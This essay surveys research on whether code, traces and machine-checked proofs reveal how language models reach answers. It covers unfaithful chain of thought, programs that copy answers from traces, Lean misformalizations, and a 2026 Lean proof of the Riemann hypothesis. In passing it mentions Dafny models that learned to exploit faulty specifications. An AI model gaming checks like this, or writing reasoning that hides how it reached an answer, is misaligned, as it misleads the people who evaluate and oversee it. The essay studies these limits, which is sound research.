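Other work suggests that reasoning with code need not be shallow. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models with an interpreter more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a model writes one plan in prose and carries out every later step in code, so a judge who reads only the prose would miss most of the derivation.

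### When the difference matters

*Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) presents search and systematic checking as work that a model can sensibly hand to an interpreter while it plans in ordinary language. *MathArena* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of recent competition problems, treats right answers from brute-force enumeration as misleading evidence of mathematical reasoning. These views are compatible, because a complete search can prove an answer correct and still reveal little about whether the model could solve a problem too large to search.

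Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. A problem with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations, which a computer can try in seconds. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰, and trying a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If a benchmark contains only small cases, its score may be a poor measure of how a model would do on large ones.

A program that prices all 500 possible delivery routes is enough to find the cheapest one. An elegant derivation would add work and new chances for error. But a claim about every n needs either a proof or a bound that makes the search complete. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving competition problems, includes a prompt that forbids a proof from asserting something for all N after checking only N = 1 to 3.

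It also helps if the model marks an answer as unproven when it has no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of MathArena that uses questions from recent research papers and lets models use Python and other mathematical software. In the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented all of them as guesses. This helps someone decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't show how many of the right answers were also guesses.

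Knowing why an answer is correct is most useful when the question changes. A search that finds 43 for the chess piece on the 7 × 7 board has to start again on a 9 × 9 board, but the argument about alternating columns applies directly. The four even-numbered columns have 36 cells, so no route can visit more than 73.

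## Whether the executable solution shows how the model reached its answer

A correct program shows a valid method for reaching the answer, but not whether the model used that method. For example, a model that has memorized that a square of side 4 has a perimeter of 16 can still write a program that multiplies the side by four. The program prints 16, but the model had that answer before writing it.

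Three claims about an executable solution are easy to confuse:

- The program is correct, meaning that it computes what the question asks for.
- The program produced the answer that the model reported.
- The program describes the procedure that the model itself used.

Running the program on new inputs gives evidence that it is correct. By reporting only the interpreter's output, a system can also guarantee that the program produced the answer. Neither step shows how the model arrived at the program, because the interpreter receives only the finished code, not what the network computed before and while writing it.

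A program can also describe the model's procedure accurately and still give the wrong answer. If a model gives a square's area when asked for its perimeter, s*s may be exactly what it calculated.

*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) calls reasoning faithful if the written steps are the ones the model followed to reach its answer. It describes an early test by Lanham and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps. The results varied widely, and larger models tended to be less faithful.

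### Code written as the solution

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to remove this problem by design. A language model translates the question into a formal language such as Python, and a deterministic solver runs the result to get the answer. With GPT-4 and Codex, the method reached at least 95% accuracy on six datasets. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same two steps for logic problems, and describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the model formulates the problem correctly.

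In both cases, the program is guaranteed to have produced the answer, but this does not show how the model came to write the code. The model may have solved the problem first.

Newer models usually start solving the problem before they write the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models that write a long reasoning trace before the program, using problems about scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. Although the models were instructed to let the program find the solution, they tried out values in 85% of 2,000 traces, and in 77% these passages contained a complete answer. A language model labelled the traces and agreed with a human on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

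Most of the programs then computed the answer again from the constraints. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the answer in the trace:

- 47 printed the answer without computing it. Of these, 40 came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one kind of problem.
- 88 computed an answer, but with some of the decisions already fixed in the code.
- 28 searched in an order, or with a tie-breaking rule, that led the search to the answer in the trace.

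Checking a program's output cannot detect the copying. Of the programs that only printed an answer, all 26 with a right answer passed and all 19 with a wrong one failed.

The programs that did compute the answer again are harder to interpret. When both the trace and the program gave a complete answer, the answers matched in 88% of cases. In those cases the model reached the same answer in two ways, and the program shows only one of them. When the answer in the trace was wrong, 32% of these programs corrected it, but 37 of 84 returned the same wrong answer. Those 37 may have repeated a misreading of the question, or the labelling may have missed some copying.

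Amonkar and colleagues also found a way to stop the models from solving the problem first. They replaced the values in the question with placeholders and gave the program the values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the traces and did not lower accuracy. For the square, the model would write a program for a side s, and the 4 would be supplied later. The model could not then copy 16 from memory, but it could still have recalled, derived, or guessed the formula 4*s, and the program would look the same in each case.

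The count requires the full trace. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide at most a summary of the trace for their closed models, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the count on those models.

### Code translated from a written solution

In some systems, the model solves the problem in prose and a second step translates the prose into code. The program is then evidence about the model's reasoning only if it matches the prose, and the translation can add errors or fix ones the model made.

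*Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called PROVE. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a translator turns each one into Python. PROVE discards every solution whose answer differs from its program's output, then selects the most common answer among the rest.

In a sample of solutions to grade-school problems, the programs matched 97.3% of the right solutions and 33.9% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's solutions were right, about 74% of those that matched would be right.

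In one published case, the written solution counted three zebras where there were four, but the program translated from it used the right number. The mismatch exposed the mistake, which helps when choosing an answer. But because the translator had corrected the mistake, the program was no longer a record of the written solution.

The other case asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. The written solution starts from all 720 arrangements and subtracts the 144 in which the three sit in one block. It does not subtract the arrangements in which only two of them are neighbours, so it gets 576. GPT-4o translated the argument into code step by step, the code returned 576, and the solution passed. The correct count comes from seating the other four people first, in 6 ways, and then putting the three into different gaps between them,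 in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, which gives 6 × 24 = 144.

The translator in this example received the question along with the solution, so it could have solved the problem itself. That may explain part of PROVE's success. On grade-school problems, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 41.3% with ordinary voting to 59.5% with PROVE. The translator was Phi-3-mini, a much better model that solves about 86% of these problems in a single attempt. When Phi-3-mini's programs checked its own solutions, accuracy rose only from 92.2% to 93.1%, although there was less room to improve.

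*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the trace into a small formal language in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. A program redoes the calculations, and a language model judges the deductions that the program cannot check. The program did 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps for AIME competition problems, but only 2.8% for stories about family relationships.

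*VeryTrace* uses one language model call to list the facts and constraints from the question alone, and a separate call to translate the trace. The calls are separate because a translator that has read the trace might hide the trace's errors. For example, if a robot must not enter a certain cell but the trace sends it through that cell, the translator might leave out the rule, and the trace would then appear valid.

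| Task | Translation in two stages | Translation in one stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Robot planning | 94.7% | 88.4% |
| Family relationships | 69.3% | 70.7% |

The AIME difference is one problem out of 30, so the planning result is the main evidence that the separation helps. The separation also covers only the constraints, and the second call still sees the question and can mask a faulty step. On grade-school solutions with known errors, the complete checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

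Zhong and colleagues also had a language model rate the "faithfulness" of the translations, meaning how closely the formal version matches the prose. A perfect translation would get full marks even if the model had made up the trace after reaching its answer.

### Changing a number in the question

One way to test a trace against the model's behaviour is to use it to predict what the model will do next. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, does this without a reference answer or a second language model. The method has four steps:

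1. Collect the equations in the trace.
2. Turn them into a program. A number that appears in the question becomes an input, a number that equals an earlier result becomes a reference to that result, and any other number stays as it is.
3. Change one number in the question and run the program with the new value.
4. Ask the model the changed question. If its answer equals the program's output, the test supports the trace. Otherwise it refutes the trace.

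Hegde's example is a well-known school problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. LLaMA-2-7B-chat wrote 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82.

The resulting program multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, subtracts the eggs eaten, subtracts the eggs baked, and multiplies by the price.

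| Question | Program's output | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price of $5 instead of $2 | 5 × 41 = 205 | 450 | 45 |
| 32 eggs instead of 16 | (32 × 3 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both changes refute the trace. Every equation in it is true, so a check of the arithmetic would have found nothing.

In 67.1% of the model's wrong traces, no equation is false, because the model chose the wrong calculation and carried it out correctly. Hegde also built a detector that uses only the trace, checking it for signs of error such as false equations and unused numbers. Given a random wrong trace and a random right one, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 74.1% of the time. But it flagged only 12% of the traces with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of the right traces.

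#### What the verdicts are worth

Hegde ran the test on GSM8K. Of 1,319 questions, 937 had a number that the method could safely change, and it could also read the first trace for 847 of those.

| Verdict | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

Support from the test nearly doubles the chance that a trace is right. Refutation is weaker evidence. The test refuted 45.5% of the right traces (122 of 268), mainly because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. For example, a trace with the right method predicts $45 when the price rises to $5, but the test refutes it if the model wrongly answers $40.

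The duck example is ambiguous in the same way. Both of the model's new answers were wrong, and neither followed from the old trace. The trace may have misdescribed what the model had done, or it may have been accurate and the model did something else the second time. Hegde therefore uses the program only as a testable interpretation of the trace and makes no claim about what happens inside the network.

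The conversion to a program can also go wrong. The correct solution for the square's perimeter is "four equal sides, so 4 × 4 = 16". Both 4s match the side length in the question, so the rules replace both with s and produce s*s. For a side of 5, this program predicts 25 but a good model answers 20, so a correct trace fails the test.

The opposite failure occurs when the model repeats its mistake. If it consistently calculates a perimeter as the side times itself, it answers 25 for a side of 5, the program also gives 25, and the test supports the trace. That result is reasonable as a judgment that the trace describes the model's procedure, but wrong as a judgment that the answer is correct. The test works as a check on answers only because this model's mistakes did not reliably recur, and even so it supported 40 of the 180 traces that had a wrong plan.

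Hegde tested only LLaMA-2-7B, which is very weak by current standards. It solved 27.8% of the GSM8K questions on the first attempt, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size and was released a year later, solved 87.5% in tests by Toh and colleagues. A stronger model should produce fewer false refutations because it would answer more of the changed questions correctly. But if its remaining mistakes are consistent misreadings, more of its wrong traces would also pass.

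#### When a retry pays

A system that suspects an answer can ask the model to try again, but the new attempt may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a detector flags N answers, and a fraction p of them (its precision) are wrong. Retries repair a fraction R of the wrong answers and damage a fraction D of the right ones. The system gains NpR right answers and loses N(1 − p)D, so the net change is

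N × (pR − (1 − p)D)

This is positive when pR > (1 − p)D. Adding pD to both sides gives p(R + D) > D, so a retry pays only if

p > D / (R + D)

Hegde's trace-only detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (74.6%). At those rates, retries break even when the detector's precision is 0.746 / (0.123 + 0.746), or 85.9%. The detector's precision was 87.6%, so the system gained only eight correct answers.

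Refutations from the changed-question test would not have been precise enough to decide which answers to retry. Of the 606 refuted traces, 484 were wrong, a precision of 79.9%. At the same rates of repair and damage, retrying them would have lost more correct answers than it gained. Hegde instead used support from the test to choose between the first answer and the retry. This raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

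A perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 answers, or five percentage points, because the model rarely succeeded on a second attempt. If retries fixed half of the wrong answers and still spoiled correct ones at the same rate, the required precision would drop to about 60%. The formula applies to any model, though the rates may differ from those measured here.

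### Traces of a search algorithm

People can disagree about whether a reasoning step written in prose is valid. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training models on traces in a formal notation that a machine can check completely.

Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, each with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. Each time A* adds or closes a cell, the trace records the cell's position and its two distances.

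The checker replays the trace entry by entry. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that is not on the list. It also rejects a trace if the search never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one the model gave. A separate check accepts any legal path that reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

The models had about 380 million parameters, and each trained on 500,000 mazes and nothing else. Some learned from the correct traces. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with its own correct path but the search trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on.

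| Mazes | Traces in training | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| | Mismatched | 83.3% | 0% |
| Caves with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| | Mismatched | 89.1% | 0% |

Even after training only on correct traces, the cave model gave an invalid trace with almost one in five of its correct paths. Correct paths came with invalid traces more often on harder problems. A corridor model trained on 50,000 mazes produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct paths when the search was about as long as those in training, but for only 51.8% when the search was considerably longer.

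More surprisingly, the models trained on mismatched traces, which always described the wrong maze, did at least as well as the others on mazes like those in training, and far better than the model without traces. Producing such a trace clearly helped, but it would be a mistake to read it as the model's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make correct answers more likely to have valid traces. It raised the cave model's share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor model, the share of valid traces rose by about one point.

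These results may not apply to large language models. The maze models had never seen ordinary language and learned to imitate an algorithm chosen for them, in a notation with 944 symbols. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after training Qwen3 8B, a general language model, on the same kinds of data. Model size is therefore a less convincing explanation for the results, but Qwen3 8B was also trained to copy traces it had been given.

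The validity measure is also strict, because one bad entry among hundreds invalidates the whole trace. Longer traces therefore have more chances to fail, even if the model is no worse at each step. This probably explains only part of the decline. If the error rate per entry had stayed constant, validity would have dropped from 87.9% at around 2,250 symbols to about 78% at 4,250, but it dropped to 51.8%.

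The mismatched training taught the models to treat the trace as unrelated to the maze. A model trained on relevant traces may still depend on the traces it writes. The experiment proves that traces can improve answers without meaning what they appear to mean, but not that they generally do.

An invalid trace can still be faithful, because the checker compares the trace with the rules of A*, not with the computation inside the model. A model could carry out a faulty search and report it accurately, or it could write a valid A* trace but find the path by other means.

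### Recovering the answer from the steps

*TRUE* tests whether a separate executor can recover the answer using only the model's steps, which must not state the answer. The success rate depends strongly on the subject. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the executor recovered 98.1% of the right answers on GSM8K and 95.4% on the harder MATH problems, averaged over four ways of prompting. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, it recovered 38.5%.

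When a model's answer is right but the executor fails to recover it, *TRUE* interprets this as a hidden failure of the reasoning. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, two prompts gave almost the same accuracy, 71.5% for ordinary chain of thought and 70.0% for a prompt that asks for a plan first. But the executor failed to recover 4.2% of the right answers from the first prompt and 54.3% of those from the second, a difference that checking only final answers would have missed.

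However, a solution can fail even if the model followed its steps. If a step is "find the birthplace of the film's director", the executor may lack that fact and is not allowed to add it. The model could have followed exactly that step using its own knowledge.

The executor also relies on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to interpret each step before conventional software does the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini may misread a clear step or fill in a missing one. If it fills gaps the same way the explanation's author does, incomplete steps would look complete.

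Even a perfect executor could show only that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer. Suppose a model recalls that the perimeter is 16 and, when asked for an explanation, writes "multiply the number of sides by the length of a side", with both values given as inputs. The executor gets 16 and the explanation passes. If the model had accurately written that it recalled the number 16, it would have broken the rule against stating the answer.

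## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A formal proof can establish more about a theorem than any number of test runs, because it covers every case the theorem mentions. It still does not show how the model found its answer, because a model can discover a theorem one way and write its proof another way. Lean, the language of the earlier one-line proof about the square, is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

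### Statement, proof, kernel and axioms

Lean's website has a short example about factorials. The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so the factorial of 4 is 24.

```
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n+1 => (n + 1) * factorial n

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The top three lines define the factorial. It is 1 for 0, and for n + 1 it is n + 1 times the factorial of n. The text between `theorem` and `:=` is the statement that the factorial of every natural number is greater than 0. The rest is a proof by induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and then proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. An automatic tool, `grind`, fills in the details.

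`grind` produces a detailed proof, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. If a bug in `grind` led to an invalid step, the kernel would reject the proof, so nobody has to trust `grind`. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

Proofs also need starting points. Lean's mathematics normally rests on three axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof:

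- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- If a collection has at least one member, a proof may pick one.
- If a construction treats related objects as the same, as fractions do with 1/2 and 2/4, those objects become equal.

A user can add further axioms, or write `sorry` to skip a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's tick beside a theorem appears even if the theorem depends on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`.

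When the kernel accepts `factorial_pos`, the statement follows from the definition and the axioms for every n. Tests cannot establish that. A Java program that computes factorials with 64-bit integers gives a positive result for every n from 0 to 20. At n = 21, the factorial is too large to store, and the program returns −4,249,290,049,419,214,848.

The Lean proof is about a function whose values can be arbitrarily large, so it does not cover the Java program. It also proves only that the values are positive. A function that returned 1 for every n would satisfy the same statement, so the theorem is no evidence that `factorial` computes factorials.

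### Assumptions that contradict each other

A theorem can be true only because its assumptions never hold together. Suppose someone cuts a 20-metre rope into two pieces, one of them 3 metres longer than the other, and the question asks for the length of the longer piece. The answer is 11.5 metres. A model answers 12 and writes this:

```
theorem longer_piece (x y : ℕ)
    (h₁ : x + y = 20) (h₂ : x = y + 3) : x = 12 := by
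  omega
```

Lean accepts the proof. The symbol ℕ restricts x and y to whole numbers, and `omega` is a tool for whole-number arithmetic. Substituting the second assumption into the first gives 2y + 3 = 20, so 2y = 17, which is impossible for a whole number. The theorem's conclusion only has to hold when both assumptions do. Since they never do, no values of x and y can contradict the theorem, and Lean would also accept it with the conclusion x = 1000.

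Neither assumption looks wrong, because the mistake lies in the choice of ℕ. One way to find it is to replace the conclusion with `False`. If Lean can still prove the theorem, the assumptions contradict each other. Failing to find such a proof doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, but a single example that satisfies both does. With real numbers in place of ℕ, x = 11.5 and y = 8.5 satisfy both assumptions, so x = 12 can no longer be proved.

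An added axiom can cause the same problem. If a library declares 2 × 3 = 7 as an axiom, every statement becomes provable. Unlike the assumptions about the rope, the axiom does not appear in the theorem's statement, so a reader has to look for it with `#print axioms`.

### Statements that mean something else

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (For real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1.) All three compile, meaning Lean accepts them as well-formed.

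In the faithful version, some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Another version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. The last version reverses the order of the quantifiers, so it requires only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, because x can be y.

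The false version is less dangerous, because nobody can prove it. Xena's blog post on how to read such proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a similar example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The reversed version has a very short proof, which the kernel would accept.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the even number, the statement required only that subtracting the even number from their sum give 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted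 the proof, and checking it with another would not have exposed the mistake. Testing the statement on 20 does, because 3 + 3 is 6.

### How often models mistranslate

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. It can encode the wrong statement, just as the solver models in earlier sections can encode the wrong problem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged that it matched the original. In the worst case, an agent with access to Lean and other tools produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements but faithful ones for only 57.7%, so about a third of the translations that compiled were not faithful by this test.

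Some of those failures may be the judges' mistakes. The judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample, and when they erred, they mostly rejected faithful translations. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's error messages, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional translations that compiled.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations.

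Research-level statements remain difficult to formalize. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark drawn from theoretical computer science papers, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements, compared with 15% of the formal proofs and 13% of the prose proofs.

*FormalTCS* checks a model's translation against a trusted reference version by testing whether each implies the other. This catches translations that are too weak or too strong, but it requires a correct reference to exist already. The check must also limit the proof methods the prover may use. For example, the faithful and reversed versions of the maximum theorem mean different things, but both are true, so a prover that could prove each one outright could show that each implies the other.

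Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but isn't the one a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

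### Specifications for programs

A proof that a program meets its specification has the same weakness, and some of the Dafny models described at the start had learned to exploit it. Even experts write faulty specifications. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny benchmark, and its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

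One proposed test needs no reference specification. Dafny must first prove that the code meets the specification, and then that the specification allows only the output the code returns.

One example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with a specification that requires only a result of at least a. The code meets this specification. But for a = 3 and b = 5, the specification also allows 3, 4 and 100, so the reverse proof, that every result the specification allows is the one the code returns, fails. When both proofs succeed, any other program that meets the specification must return the same results as the code.

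The test can't detect a mistake that the code and the specification share. If both give the perimeter of a square as s*s, they match. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a language model translate the specification back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. The test also works poorly for questions with more than one correct answer. If a list contains the same value twice, a search may correctly return either position, but a specification that allows both would fail.

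The benchmark contains 2,389 problems. The best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025), solved 75.81% of an earlier, simpler benchmark but none of these problems, even with four attempts at each.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It had 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, and no accompanying paper to explain the argument.

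The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that Xena had published nine days earlier.

**Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It fits on one line:

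| Part of the statement | Meaning | If someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | The statement would cover numbers that are not zeros, and be false |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | s = −2 is a counterexample |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | The statement remains equivalent |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is 1/2 | Nothing is left to prove |

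Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* describes how Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came to include the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler's first version lacked the condition, and two mathematicians pointed out that if the assigned value were 0, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission would have been harmless.

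Dozens of people compiled the Lean code and obtained the same exported proof. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

**Does it prove that statement?** Something in the 17 million lines could have changed what the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to, so volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem in the release, including the definitions they depend on, and found an exact match. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

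Several kernels checked that the proof is valid, because any one kernel can have a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a case from July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug, and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it because of a different bug. The developers had a fix for Lean's bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it.

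Two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, reduce this risk because they come with proofs of their reliability. The con-leche proof shows that everything the kernel accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory. The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works correctly (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Lean's official kernel also checked the proof, so the case for trusting con-leche is partly circular. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

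Checking the Riemann proof took surprisingly little time. In Sutherland's runs, nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one construction in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof.

#### What a reader has to trust

A reader could rely on the result without following the 17 million lines. The Lean Language Reference lists what remains to be trusted after checks like these:

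- Lean's logic is sound.
- The comparison tool and the sandbox that isolates the code work properly.
- No bug affects all the kernels at once.
- The separate file with the statement contains no human error.

The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Those statements came with the release, not from Mathlib, so Mathlib's earlier vetting did not cover them. But the statements of all five theorems total only about twenty lines, which number theorists can read themselves if they trust the Mathlib definitions.

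A theorem's formal statement is not always short. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because mathematicians already accept the theorem, and a mistake in a definition could easily have made the formal version false. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

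### A proof that nobody has understood

The kernels verified the reasoning in the Riemann proof in the sense that they checked every step, although the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), says "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Final-answer matching, by contrast, can accept an unjustified step or two errors that cancel out. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a kernel would reject.

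The kernels did not check how Claude found the proof or any explanation in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model asked to formalize a written proof may replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. Lean then confirms the theorem, but the written proof remains unchecked. They argue that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has such a mismatch between its written and formal versions.

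Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Experts can still agree on what one line about the zeta function means, because the result only rules out a method that works for all texts.

Some philosophers would not call the Lean code a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". A mathematician can already use the Lean theorem to establish results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis, but needs to know how the method works to adapt it to a new problem. In the chessboard example, the argument about alternating columns helped with a larger board, while the search had to start again.

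A valid proof can contain many unnecessary steps. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge expected most of the material to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems and passed checking by six kernels.

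Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, with the help of three AI systems, to make the proof readable for number theorists. The draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them.

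## Using executable checks in evaluation

A formal proof covers every case, but it needs a precise statement of each problem and a model that can prove it. Benchmarks with hundreds of problems usually rely on tests instead. Some researchers test the model by asking it for a general program and running that program on many inputs. Others change the numbers in a question, compute the new correct answers with their own reference program, and ask the model the altered questions.

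For the square, a model tested on a benchmark of general programs would write a function that computes the perimeter from any side length, and the function would be run on 4, 5 and 10. On a benchmark of changed numbers, the model would not have to write code. It would give the perimeter at side 4, then at 5 and 10, and its answers would be compared with those computed by the benchmark's own code, 4*s.

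### Running a general program on many inputs

*UTMath* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,053 mathematical problems with an average of 68 test cases each. A model solves a problem only if its program passes every case.

The problems come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of whole-number sequences. One entry lists the numbers that are not the sum of the divisors of any whole number. It includes 2 but not 3, which is the sum of the divisors of 2 (1 and 2). The model has to write a program that produces the terms of such a sequence.

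Yang and colleagues started with 23,238 of the database's main sequences. They removed finite sequences, those that nobody can extend without new mathematical ideas, those without a published program or formula, and those that GPT-4o judged too simple to need reasoning. GPT-4o also rewrote the often terse descriptions, and people checked that the meaning had not changed.

The researchers used the terms listed in the database as easy test cases. To get harder ones, they used the Mathematica code that many entries include to compute as many terms as it could in ten seconds, up to one million, and took the last ten.

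These later terms test efficiency as well as correctness. For the divisor sequence, a simple program can check each number n by adding up the divisors of every number up to n. It can stop there because every number is one of its own divisors, so the divisors of a larger number add up to more than n. This method is correct, but it repeats the same sums for every new n. A faster program computes the sums once and stores them. The simple program may fail the test by running out of time on a late term, even though its mathematics is right. The result can also depend on the computer, so Yang and colleagues recommend that everyone use the same processor.

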